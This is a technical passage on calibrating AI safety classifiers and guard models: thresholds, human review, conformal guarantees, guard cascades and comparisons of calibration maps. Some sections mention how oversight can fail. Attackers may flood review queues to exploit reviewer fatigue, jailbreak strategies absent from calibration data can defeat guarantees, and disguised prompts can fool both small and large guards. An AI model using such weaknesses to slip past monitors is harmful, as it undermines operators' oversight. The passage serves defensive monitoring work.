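Suppose a false alarm costs $C_{\text{fa}}$, a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. For an item with probability of harm $p$, flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{fa}}$ and passing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging costs no more than passing when

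$$p\ \ge\ \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{fa}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.0196. In the twelve-prompt example, prompts 8 to 10 had a probability of 0.0198 after the correction to traffic that is 1% harmful. This is slightly above the threshold, so the filter flags them.

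A tiny error in the base rate can reverse that decision. The block's likelihood ratio is 2, so its odds of harm are twice the base-rate odds. They reach 1 to 50 only if the base rate is at least 0.990%. If the true base rate is 0.98%, the block's probability of harm is 0.0194 and the filter should pass it. Distinguishing a base rate of 1% from one of 0.99% would take a random sample of nearly four million labelled prompts.

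The wrong choice adds little loss, because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near the threshold. Among 100,000 prompts at a 1% base rate, the block contains about 333 harmful prompts and 16,500 harmless ones. Passing them all is as bad as 16,667 false alarms, and flagging them all produces 16,500. But flagging the block adds almost 17,000 items to the workload.

Many operators can't quantify how bad a miss is, but they can use the rule to work out what an existing threshold implies about it. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer for AI agents that use tools, requires confirmation when a plan breaks no written rule but has a calibrated risk of 0.70 or more. If that risk is the true chance of harm, the threshold makes sense only if an unnecessary confirmation is 2.3 times as bad as letting a harmful plan run. Few operators would accept that ratio for serious harms.

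### What blocks do to a threshold

A threshold on the calibrated probability flags whole blocks, so the number of flagged items changes in jumps as the threshold moves. The table shows this for 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, using the twelve-prompt map with artificial labels at the ends.

| Threshold | Prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 333 | 333 |
| 0.015 | 17,167 | 667 |
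| 0.008 | 33,833 | 833 |
| 0.004 | 67,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.025 to 0.020 adds no flags, but lowering it further to 0.0195 multiplies the number of flags by about 50. Refitting the map can cause a similar jump at a fixed threshold if a large block's probability crosses it.

A real calibration set produces more blocks than this, but a small one still leaves few thresholds to choose from. *NEXUS* had only 60 calibration items, which can form at most 14 blocks. It used Platt scaling, citing the risk that isotonic regression would overfit so few items, even though isotonic regression had a slightly lower Brier score (0.038 against 0.041).

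Isotonic regression merges some confidence levels, which leaves fewer places to set a threshold. In Shen's tests of small question-answering models, it removed about three-quarters of the levels. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map preserves every available trade-off between the share of questions a model answers by itself and its error rate on them. Isotonic regression keeps only the trade-offs at the edges of the blocks it merges.

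Suppose reviewers can handle 5,000 prompts a day from the traffic in the table. Flagging the top block sends them 333 prompts, and flagging the next block as well brings the total to 17,167. The operator can send the top block and then fill the remaining 4,667 places from the next block, highest raw scores first.

If an operator always flags a fixed share of traffic, a strictly increasing calibration map has no effect on decisions. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) confirmed this for rules that accept or reject a model's predictions on altered images. With thresholds set to accept 80% of unaltered images, Platt scaling changed no decisions in any of the 88 combinations of model and data source. But with a fixed probability threshold of 0.9, Platt scaling reduced the error rate among accepted predictions from 7.9% to 5.4% on one source.

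### When human review is worth its cost

Review adds a third action with its own cost, $r$ per item. Suppose reviewers never block harmless items but miss a share $m$ of harmful ones. Reviewing an item then has an expected cost of $r+m\,p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Comparing this with the costs of passing and blocking gives two thresholds, and review is the cheapest action between them:

$$\frac{r}{(1-m)\,C_{\text{miss}}}\ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{C_{\text{fa}}-r}{C_{\text{fa}}+m\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

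The table uses a false-alarm cost of 1, a miss cost of 50 and a review cost of 0.2.

| Harmful items that reviewers miss | Review from | Block from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0040 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.0042 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.0050 | 0.07 |

The lower threshold barely moves, but the upper one falls steeply. When misses do very serious harm and reviewers overlook one harmful item in five, automatic blocking has a lower expected loss than human review for any item with more than a 7% chance of being harmful. Operators should therefore measure reviewers' miss rate, for example by placing items with known labels in the queue.

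That miss rate may also rise with the workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) takes earlier models of reviewers who tire and have limited time, and applies them to the approval of AI agents' actions. It also discusses fatigue as something attackers could exploit. An attacker who floods the queue with borderline items may get a harmful one past a tired reviewer.

Many systems choose items for review by the classifier's confidence in its verdict, which treats a 10% chance of harm and a 90% chance alike. This works if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 50 times as bad, passing an item with a 10% chance of harm is as bad on average as five false alarms, even though the classifier's confidence is 90%. The review band should then cover mostly low probabilities of harm.

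Confidence is useful for choosing what to review only if the classifier's mistakes tend to have low confidence. Hu found that removing the least confident items lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, but by very different amounts. Averaged over all possible shares of items sent to review, the remaining error rate was 8.2% for Gemma-2-9B and 24.6% for OLMo-2-7B, although OLMo had the lower expected calibration error.

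Better calibration can reduce the number of reviews. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small guard with and without a penalty for miscalibrated confidence, then set each version's threshold on development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On new benchmarks, the version trained with the penalty decided about three-quarters of cases, while the version trained without it decided only about two-fifths. The version without the penalty could still look accurate on the cases it decided, because they were mostly easy.

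### Setting a threshold from harmless items

Security teams often begin with a limit on false alarms. Bista and colleagues give the example of a team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, analysts receive about 500 legitimate emails each day, compared with about 750 at a rate of 1.5%.

Their system, ConformalGuard, sets the threshold by ranking each new email against emails known to be harmless. With $n$ harmless calibration emails, an email with score $s$ gets the value

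$$\frac{1+\text{number of calibration emails scoring at least } s}{n+1},$$

and the system flags it if this value is at most the target rate. With 2,000 calibration emails and a target of 1%, at most 19 of them may score as high as the new email. If the new email is harmless and exchangeable with the other 2,000, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 ranks. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is just under 1%, and ties can only reduce it. This is a conformal guarantee, meaning that it relies on exchangeability and assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

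Bista and colleagues collected 39,935 emails from public sources and tested three scorers. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for the task and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability. They compared the conformal threshold with thresholds chosen on 3,742 validation emails, using raw, temperature-scaled and isotonic scores. The table gives false-alarm rates and recall (the share of harmful emails caught) on 7,991 test emails. For all three scorers, the threshold on temperature-scaled scores gave the same results as the threshold on raw scores.

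| Scorer | Distinct scores | Raw | Isotonic | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, recall 0.996 | 1.3%, recall 0.997 | 0.6%, recall 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, recall 0.938 | 4.0%, recall 0.938 | 0.8%, recall 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, recall 0.887 | 1.5%, recall 0.887 | 0.1%, recall 0.564 |

Claude's 4.0% is too far above the target to be bad luck. At that rate, about 68 of the 1,705 harmless validation emails would score above the threshold, but the limit was 17. The likely cause is a large group of tied scores at the threshold, and a PAV block can cause the same error. The operator can avoid it by counting the harmless items that each possible threshold would flag and choosing the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. On Claude's scores, this count would probably have given the same threshold as the conformal method. Bista and colleagues acknowledge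 that a well-chosen raw threshold can match theirs exactly.

Conformal thresholds can't split ties either. With GPT-4o's scores, the next possible threshold would have exceeded the limit, so the method stopped at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and missed more than a third of the harmful emails it could have caught. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 0.800 but left the decision on 17% of emails to chance. In a separate test with randomness in GPT-4o's answers, averaging three answers per email gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 0.732, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

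For BERT, the practical gain from the conformal threshold was modest. In simulated traffic with 2% harmful emails, it produced 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails, compared with 83 for the raw threshold. Both were within the 1% limit on false alarms, so an operator could have got much the same reduction by raising the raw threshold slightly.

These results may not carry over to guard models. In the phishing detection task, 71% of the harmful emails were ordinary spam rather than phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are also well behind current models. A simple classifier identified an email's source collection 97.7% of the time, so the scores may partly reflect where each email came from.

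### A probability or a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a filter flags, while a probability estimates how likely a particular item is to be harmful. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, so the false-alarm rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to block a flagged prompt automatically. Applying the cost rule requires a probability for each item, and so does combining several filters in one review queue.

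An operator can set a threshold to meet a false-alarm limit without harmful examples or a base rate. Berlin, of Cisco AI Defense, argues in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) that attacks change quickly while harmless traffic stays fairly stable. Berlin's method maps scores to false-alarm rates, so that 0.1% of harmless inputs always have a calibrated score of 0.5 or higher, and 0.01% have a score of 0.7 or higher. An operator can then keep the same thresholds after each retraining, for example blocking at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and raising an alert at 1%.

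Estimating a false-alarm rate $p$ to within a relative error $e$ about 95% of the time takes $4/(e^2p)$ harmless examples, according to Berlin's planning formula. For a rate of 0.1% and a relative error of 25%, that is 64,000 examples. A test on credit-card fraud used about 60,000 harmless transactions for calibration. For targets from 10% down to 0.1%, the false-alarm rates on new data were within 2.3% of the target. At the 0.01% target, only 13 of 139,315 harmless transactions crossed the threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%.

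The conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 2,000 harmless items, a 1% target and no ties, nearly half of all calibration sets produce a threshold that flags more than 1% of new harmless items, and one in twenty produces a threshold that flags more than about 1.4%. An operator who has promised never to exceed 1% should set a lower target.

Similar methods can limit misses. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates on conversations in which someone tries to jailbreak a chatbot. It chooses a threshold so that, with at least a chosen probability, the filter stops a new attack before the chatbot gives any unsafe response. This again assumes exchangeability. With $n$ calibration attacks, the chosen probability can't exceed $n/(n+1)$ unless the filter stops every conversation, so a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 attacks.

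The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 5% of harmless conversations to end early, 47% of attacks based on human-written prompts still succeeded against a chatbot instructed to comply. The guarantee also failed in some tests with attack strategies that weren't in the calibration set, and attackers have good reason to look for new strategies.

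Shen's certificate covers a third quantity, the error rate among the cases a model decides by itself. The method counts the errors above each candidate threshold and computes an upper limit on the true rate, with a correction for trying several thresholds. At a maximum error rate of 20%, only three of 22 combinations of model and task qualified, and none did at 10%. For a safety filter, the equivalent quantity is the share of harmful items among those it passes. With 20 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, 200 passed items without a single harmful one would certify only that this share is below 3%. Certifying that it is below 0.1% would take about 6,000 passed items, again with none harmful. Shen's proof does not cover isotonic regression because the labels determine which scores are tied, but an operator can still use PAV by fitting it on one dataset and certifying the threshold on another.

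Both calibrated probabilities and false-alarm limits become unreliable when the data changes substantially. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on one image benchmark and applied them to another. On the second benchmark, its two calibrated methods had average false-alarm rates of 17.4% and 19.5%.

### Routing between small and large guards

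The reviewer can also be another model. A cascade runs a cheap guard on everything and sends some items to a larger one, so each review costs a second model call. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) tested 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. The guards' ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before calibration. Calibration reduced it to below 2.5% in most cases. The abstract reports this result for isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling together, so it doesn't show which worked best.

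When a guard with two billion parameters passed its uncertain cases to one with eight billion, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the larger guard's, and running the two together cost 55% less than running the larger guard on every case. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every case makes up 25 percentage points of the remaining 45%. The other 20 points come from the deferred cases, so about one case in five went to the larger guard.

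Accuracy is a poor target for live traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a cascade that misses every harmful prompt loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. An operator should weigh the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms, and should also check response times, because a deferred prompt has to wait for both guards. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives 50 milliseconds as a typical limit for a guard that must finish before the chatbot starts answering.

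A second guard can correct mistakes only on the items deferred to it. *PGuard* (2026) sends only flagged responses to an external guard that reasons before giving a verdict. These were 0.215% of responses in a set of ordinary traffic, so the second guard added little computation. But it can only remove false alarms, because it never sees the harmful responses that the first guard passed. To catch those, a cascade must also defer some responses with low predicted probabilities of harm.

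*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and Wagner, 2025) trains a separate classifier to recognise the prompts that need the larger guard, instead of relying on the small guard's confidence. The paper reports that this balances computation and accuracy better than the other methods tested.

### Isotonic routing outside safety

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes routing with isotonic regression in more detail. The task was to extract details such as the camera and lens from photo-search queries. A model with 4 billion parameters answered first, and its uncertainty was measured as one minus the average gap between the probabilities of its two most likely next tokens. Isotonic regression, fitted on 22,500 labelled queries, converted this uncertainty into a probability of error. Queries whose probability of error was above a threshold went to a model with 12 billion parameters.

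Kotte proves that such a threshold is the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, under three assumptions:

- The large model costs more than the small one.
- The large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives.
- The calibrated probabilities of error are correct.

The proof treats queries within a block as interchangeable, so the router may need to send only some of them to the large model to hit the accuracy target exactly. The second assumption nearly held, since the large model's F1 score was 0.928 on the queries it received and 0.932 on all queries.

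Kotte reports an overall F1 score of 0.91 at a cost 31% lower than using the large model alone. However, the cost formula includes only the large model for a deferred query, although the small model has to run first to produce the uncertainty. The published figures imply that the router deferred about 53% of queries. Counting both models for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

The assumptions are riskier for safety filters. A prompt disguised well enough to fool a small guard may also fool a larger one from the same family, so the larger guard could be much less accurate on deferred prompts than on benchmarks. Kotte also warns that a router will miss queries on which the small model is confidently wrong. Guard models often make this mistake, since much of their overconfidence is in "safe" verdicts. An operator can estimate how many of these mistakes there are by sending the larger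 guard a random sample of the prompts that the small one confidently passed, then having people label those on which the two disagree.

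## Measuring the result and comparing PAV with other methods

A calibrated filter still makes mistakes, some because its probabilities are wrong and some because it ranks inputs in the wrong order. A better calibration map can reduce only the first kind. Speaker recognition researchers use PAV as a reference to separate the two.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Their usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, $C_{\text{llr}}$. It is a log loss in which harmful and harmless items have equal total weight, whatever their numbers. With $\ell_i$ for the log-likelihood ratio the filter gives item $i$, and $n_1$ harmful and $n_0$ harmless test items,

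$$C_{\text{llr}}=\frac{1}{2n_1}\sum_{\text{harmful}}\log_2\bigl(1+e^{-\ell_i}\bigr)+\frac{1}{2n_0}\sum_{\text{harmless}}\log_2\bigl(1+e^{\ell_i}\bigr).$$

If a map outputs probabilities, the operator converts them to log-likelihood ratios before computing $C_{\text{llr}}$, as in the base-rate correction. A filter that gives every prompt a log-likelihood ratio of 0 has a $C_{\text{llr}}$ of 1, so a value above 1 means that, averaged over thresholds, the operator would do better to ignore the scores.

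The minimum $C_{\text{llr}}$ is the value after running PAV on the test items themselves. The actual $C_{\text{llr}}$ minus this minimum is the loss due to poor calibration.

In the twelve-prompt example, PAV gives the five blocks these ratios and costs, in bits:

| Prompts | Likelihood ratio | Cost per harmful prompt | Cost per harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | none in block | 0 |
| 3–5 | 1/2 | 1.585 | 0.585 |
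| 6–7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8–10 | 2 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| 11–12 | ∞ | 0 | none in block |

The penalties for the six harmful prompts add up to $1.585+1+2(0.585)+0=3.755$, an average of 0.626. The harmless prompts have the same average, so the minimum $C_{\text{llr}}$ is 0.626.

Suppose the guard's own log-odds for the twelve prompts run from −5.5 to 5.5 in steps of 1. Half the prompts are harmful, so the log-odds can serve as log-likelihood ratios. Their $C_{\text{llr}}$ is 1.154, of which 0.528 is calibration loss. The guard ranks the prompts fairly well, but its $C_{\text{llr}}$ is worse than the 1 it would get by assigning every prompt a likelihood ratio of 1. Nearly three-quarters of the $C_{\text{llr}}$ comes from prompts 3 and 10, where the guard is confident and wrong. Dividing all the log-odds by 3 lowers $C_{\text{llr}}$ to 0.818 and the calibration loss to 0.192.

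### Decision costs across base rates

$C_{\text{llr}}$ is an average over all thresholds, and an operator uses only one or two. The normalised Bayes error-rate plot shows the loss at each. Its horizontal axis is the log-odds of the effective prior $\tilde\pi$, which combines the base rate with the relative cost of misses and false alarms. At each value, the filter flags items whose log-likelihood ratio is at least $-\ln\frac{\tilde\pi}{1-\tilde\pi}$, and the plot shows

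$$\frac{\tilde\pi\,P_{\text{miss}}+(1-\tilde\pi)\,P_{\text{fa}}}{\min(\tilde\pi,\,1-\tilde\pi)},$$

where $P_{\text{miss}}$ and $P_{\text{fa}}$ are the miss and false-alarm rates at that threshold. The denominator is the loss from ignoring the scores and either passing everything or flagging everything, whichever is better. Above 1, the filter does more harm than good.

A second, lower curve shows the loss at the best threshold anyone could have chosen with the test labels in hand. Brümmer and de Villiers point out that this is exactly the loss after fitting PAV to the test data. For the twelve prompts, three points on the plot are:

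| Effective prior | Guard's log-odds | Log-odds divided by 3 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

At an effective prior of 0.1, the original scores are twice as bad as having no filter. Dividing the scores by 3 fixes that because the guard then flags nothing, but it makes the guard worse at a prior of 0.25, even though it improves $C_{\text{llr}}$.

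An operator should therefore look at the part of the plot that matches the filter's use. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the effective prior is 0.048, or −3.0 on the horizontal axis. $C_{\text{llr}}$ gives very little weight to more extreme settings. Effective priors below 0.001 add less than 0.001 to it in total, unless the filter does worse there than one that passes everything.

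To show where the test data become sparse, Brümmer and de Villiers also mark the points on the lower curve beyond which there are fewer than 30 misses or 30 false alarms. They tested the plot on simulated scores with known likelihood ratios. Between the two marks, the lower curve almost coincided with the curve for the true ratios. Beyond the false-alarm mark, a version they had deliberately miscalibrated appeared to perform better than the true ratios.

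### When the minimum is too low

PAV can fit chance patterns in the test labels, so the minimum is too low in small samples. For example, a guard whose scores have nothing to do with harm has a true minimum of 1. If it is tested on one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmful one scores higher half the time, and PAV gives a minimum of 0. The rest of the time PAV gives 1, so the average is 0.5. With two prompts of each kind, the average over the six possible orders is 0.65. The average approaches 1 only as the test set grows.

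An artificially low minimum $C_{\text{llr}}$ makes the calibration loss look too large. This may account for part of the 0.192 left after dividing by 3, and no map fitted in advance could remove that part. An operator can estimate the size of this effect by treating the filter's probabilities as correct, repeatedly drawing random labels from them, and computing the gap between actual and minimum $C_{\text{llr}}$ each time. If the real gap is no larger than the simulated ones, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

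A PAV map has no calibration loss on the items used to fit it, so its calibration has to be measured on new test data. The map also has to be fitted with the artificial labels included, to keep $C_{\text{llr}}$ finite.

### Reliability diagrams drawn with PAV

An ordinary reliability diagram groups predictions into bins, and its shape can change with the number of bins. PAV can choose the bins instead. The operator sorts the test items by stated probability, runs PAV on their labels, and plots the fitted probability against the stated one. Predictions on the diagonal are well calibrated. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan introduced this method in 2021 as CORP, which stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based.

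Of the twelve prompts, the guard assigns prompts 3 to 5 probabilities between 0.03 and 0.18, where the curve is at 1/3. It assigns prompts 8 to 10 probabilities between 0.82 and 0.97, where the curve is at 2/3. The curve is therefore above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which is the usual sign of overconfidence.

The same fit splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

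Uncertainty, 0.25 here, is the score from always predicting the base rate. Discrimination is how much lower PAV's score is, $0.25-0.153=0.097$. Miscalibration is how much higher the guard's score is than PAV's, $0.228-0.153=0.075$. The guard is slightly better than a constant 0.5 by the Brier score, but it was worse by $C_{\text{llr}}$ because the log loss penalizes its two confident mistakes more heavily.

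An operator can add either of two kinds of uncertainty band:

- A consistency band lies around the diagonal. Draw labels at random from the stated probabilities, rerun PAV, and repeat a thousand times. At each stated probability, the band covers the middle 95% of the simulated curves. If the real curve leaves the band, the stated probabilities are probably wrong there.
- A confidence band lies around the curve itself. It comes from drawing labels from the PAV probabilities instead, and shows how precisely the data determine the curve.

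Both bands apply to one probability at a time, so a well-calibrated filter's curve will fall outside its consistency band at some point more than 5% of the time. For rare harms, both axes should use log-odds, because otherwise nearly all the items are plotted in the bottom left corner.

### How ECE misleads

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor guide to how useful a filter is. The table lists Hu's Safety-Flag results for all six general-purpose models. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because its runs mixed numerical precisions.

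| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | ECE | ECE after one fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9% | 19% | 0.126 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | 0.127 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 27% | 0.168 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 15% | 0.195 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 40% | 0.197 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 85% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B have nearly the same ECE, but OLMo misses six times as many harmful items. OLMo also loses its lead over the other ranked models after recalibration, when Mistral and Gemma both have a lower ECE. Since fitting one number can change the order, the ECE of raw scores is a poor reason to choose one classifier over another.

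A proper scoring rule applied to raw scores has the same weakness. OLMo also had the lowest log loss of the six, at 0.73. Always predicting 50% on balanced data gives a log loss of 0.69, so all six models did worse, even though Qwen2.5-32B was right 86% of the time. To compare classifiers, an operator should recalibrate each one first or use its minimum $C_{\text{llr}}$.

Hu also computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, and OLMo's was 0.31 and 0.06. The split shows which way a model errs, but it doesn't measure calibration. If a perfectly calibrated guard scores a group of prompts at 0.8, its verdict is right for every harmful prompt in the group, so the gap between confidence and accuracy on those prompts is 0.2.

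Choosing a confidence score by its ECE can mislead in the same way. For all six models, the confidence they stated in words had a lower ECE than the probability of the verdict token, but the token probability was better at identifying likely mistakes for human review.

ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. Suppose an operator tests a perfectly calibrated guard on 200 items, 20 in each of ten bins covering confidences from 50% to 100%. Chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.07, and still about 0.026 with 1,400 items. Hu pooled the seven benchmarks partly for this reason, but pooling also lets errors on different benchmarks cancel. OLMo's ECE ranged from 0.04 on one benchmark to 0.45 on another.

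Lek and colleagues supplement ECE with the share of all items that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. This share is easy to interpret and relates directly to automatic blocking. When harm is rare, operators should compute it separately for each class, because harmless items will otherwise dominate it.

### The largest comparison of calibration maps

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues compare calibration maps on a single classifier by how much each map improves a proper scoring rule on test data. A map uses only the classifier's output, so it cannot add information about which items are harmful, and any true improvement must come from better calibration. If a map merges scores whose differences were useful, the lost information reduces the measured improvement.

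Their benchmark, *CalArena*, covers nearly 2,000 dataset-model pairs. Only the 1,159 pairs with two classes are relevant here: 832 use classical models on tabular data, 314 use newer models on tabular data, and 13 use image classifiers. The table gives the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100.

| Map | Classical tabular | Newer tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
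| Spline (a smooth curve) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Centred isotonic | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Isotonic (PAV) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Ten bins of equal count | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration beat the other maps most often overall. Each fits two or three parameters. Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps beat binning, and cite as an example that centred isotonic regression outperforms the standard form. It does so for both tabular groups, but not for average improvement on images.

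ECE gives a very different ranking. On the classical tabular models, equal-count binning improved ECE the most of all the methods but had the worst result on the Brier score. Isotonic regression came fifth on ECE, twelfth on the Brier score, and sixteenth on the Kuiper metric, which measures the largest net error in any run of neighbouring predictions and needs no bins.

Isotonic regression's worst results were on log loss. The table shows the average improvement, again multiplied by 100:

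| Map | Classical tabular | Newer tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic (PAV) | −16.2 | −2.9 | −23.4 |
| Centred isotonic | −16.2 | −3.0 | −37.5 |
| Venn–Abers | 1.6 | 1.3 | 115.2 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 1.1 | 1.4 | 102.4 |

The likely cause is the zeros and ones in PAV's end blocks, which centring leaves in place. Venn–Abers prediction avoids them, and it improved log loss in all three groups. On average, it also improved the Brier score slightly more than plain PAV did. An operator can therefore fix most of PAV's poor log loss without giving up PAV.

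These results are weaker evidence about guard models than you would expect from the number of experiments. On the tabular data, the 95% intervals for Brier improvement include zero even for the best maps. The image classifiers are the closest to guard models because they were badly miscalibrated neural networks. But there were only 13 image experiments, on three datasets, and the intervals for isotonic regression and Platt scaling overlap almost completely. The benchmark didn't include language models, and an average Brier score gives little information about performance at strict thresholds.

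Platt scaling worked much better on log-odds than on probabilities, improving the Brier score on images by 3.39 rather than 1.08. Scikit-learn applies Platt scaling to whatever scores it receives, so an operator should supply log-odds. A small tree-based calibrator did better on the classical tabular models when Berta and colleagues forced its output to rise with the score, which supports using the monotonicity assumption to guard against overfitting.

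Earlier comparisons found similar results. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that Platt scaling did better with small calibration sets, and that isotonic regression did as well or better with about a thousand examples or more. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were overconfident, and that a single temperature parameter often corrected this better than more flexible calibration maps did.

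### Shape against sample size

PAV's advantage is that it can follow a curve of any rising shape. Suppose a guard gives only three scores, and an operator labels 1,000 prompts at each:

| Log-odds score | Harmful prompts | PAV | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 900 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Disguised harmful prompts could produce such a pattern. Platt scaling underestimates the risk at the lowest score, giving less than a sixth of the true value. If the operator reviews only prompts with an estimated risk above 1%, the filter passes all the low-scoring prompts, including the harmful ones. More data would not help, because no straight line fits these three points.

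With only 20 labels at each score, PAV has a larger problem than Platt scaling. There is a 67% chance that none of the 20 lowest-scoring prompts is harmful, in which case PAV estimates their risk as exactly 0. Platt scaling still gives a positive estimate because it also uses the labels at the other two scores.

In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) fitted Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration to credit-risk models on nine datasets. Calibration may have been a mistake on two of them, where the models were already well calibrated and the calibration sets had only 200 and about 264 items. It raised the ECE and made equally accurate models disagree more often about individual applicants. Cavus attributes this to flexible maps, such as isotonic regression, fitting noise. That explanation is reasonable, but the test sets were as small as the calibration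 sets, so chance could move the ECE by several percentage points.

At strict thresholds, the number of examples in the scarce class limits how well PAV can do, however large the whole set is. In the 2014 speaker comparison, PAV fell short at the lowest base rates despite 42 million training scores. Brümmer and de Villiers also report that parametric calibration usually did better than PAV on independent test data. However, they note that their parametric map works best when scores are roughly normally distributed, a condition that speaker scores may meet better than guard scores do. Brümmer and du Preez use a parametric map for calibration and PAV as the reference, so the PAV curve can show where the parametric shape is wrong.

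### Choosing a map on held-out data

An operator can settle the choice for a particular filter as follows.

1. Fix the classifier and its prompt, then split the labelled items into a fitting set, a comparison set and a final test set. Keep related items together.
2. On the fitting set, fit Platt scaling on log-odds, one slightly more flexible map such as beta calibration, and PAV with artificial labels or Venn–Abers prediction. Include the original scores, corrected only for the base rate, as another candidate.
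3. On the comparison set, compute each map's log loss with the classes weighted to match live traffic, and its normalised error rate at the effective prior the filter will use.
4. For each pair of maps, take the difference in loss item by item and bootstrap its average, resampling whole users or templates if items are related.
5. Refit the chosen map on the fitting and comparison sets together, and measure it once on the final test set.

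Keeping the prompt fixed is important because even a small change can make a fitted calibration map useless. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's miss rate on the harmful items in one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

Taking differences item by item removes most of the noise, because both maps are evaluated on the same easy and hard prompts. In the three-score example, PAV's true advantage in log loss is 0.009 per item, and it still takes about 1,300 comparison items for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Most of the advantage comes from the few harmful prompts with low scores, so a comparison set without such prompts would favour Platt scaling.

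If one map is clearly better on both measures, the operator should use it. If the two measures disagree, the operator should choose the map with the lower error rate at the filter's own threshold, provided that the rate is based on at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms. If no difference is clear, the choice depends on the number of labels. With a few hundred labels, a two-parameter map is less likely than PAV to fit noise. With enough labels to meet the rule of 30 at the threshold, PAV with artificial labels and a cap requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the curve. A parametric map needs the same cap.

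The report on the final test should include the actual and minimum $C_{\text{llr}}$, the PAV reliability diagram with its consistency band, and the number of misses and false alarms at each threshold in use. If the operator tries several maps on the final test set and keeps the best, the measured loss of that map will be too low, and an unbiased estimate will require newly labeled data.
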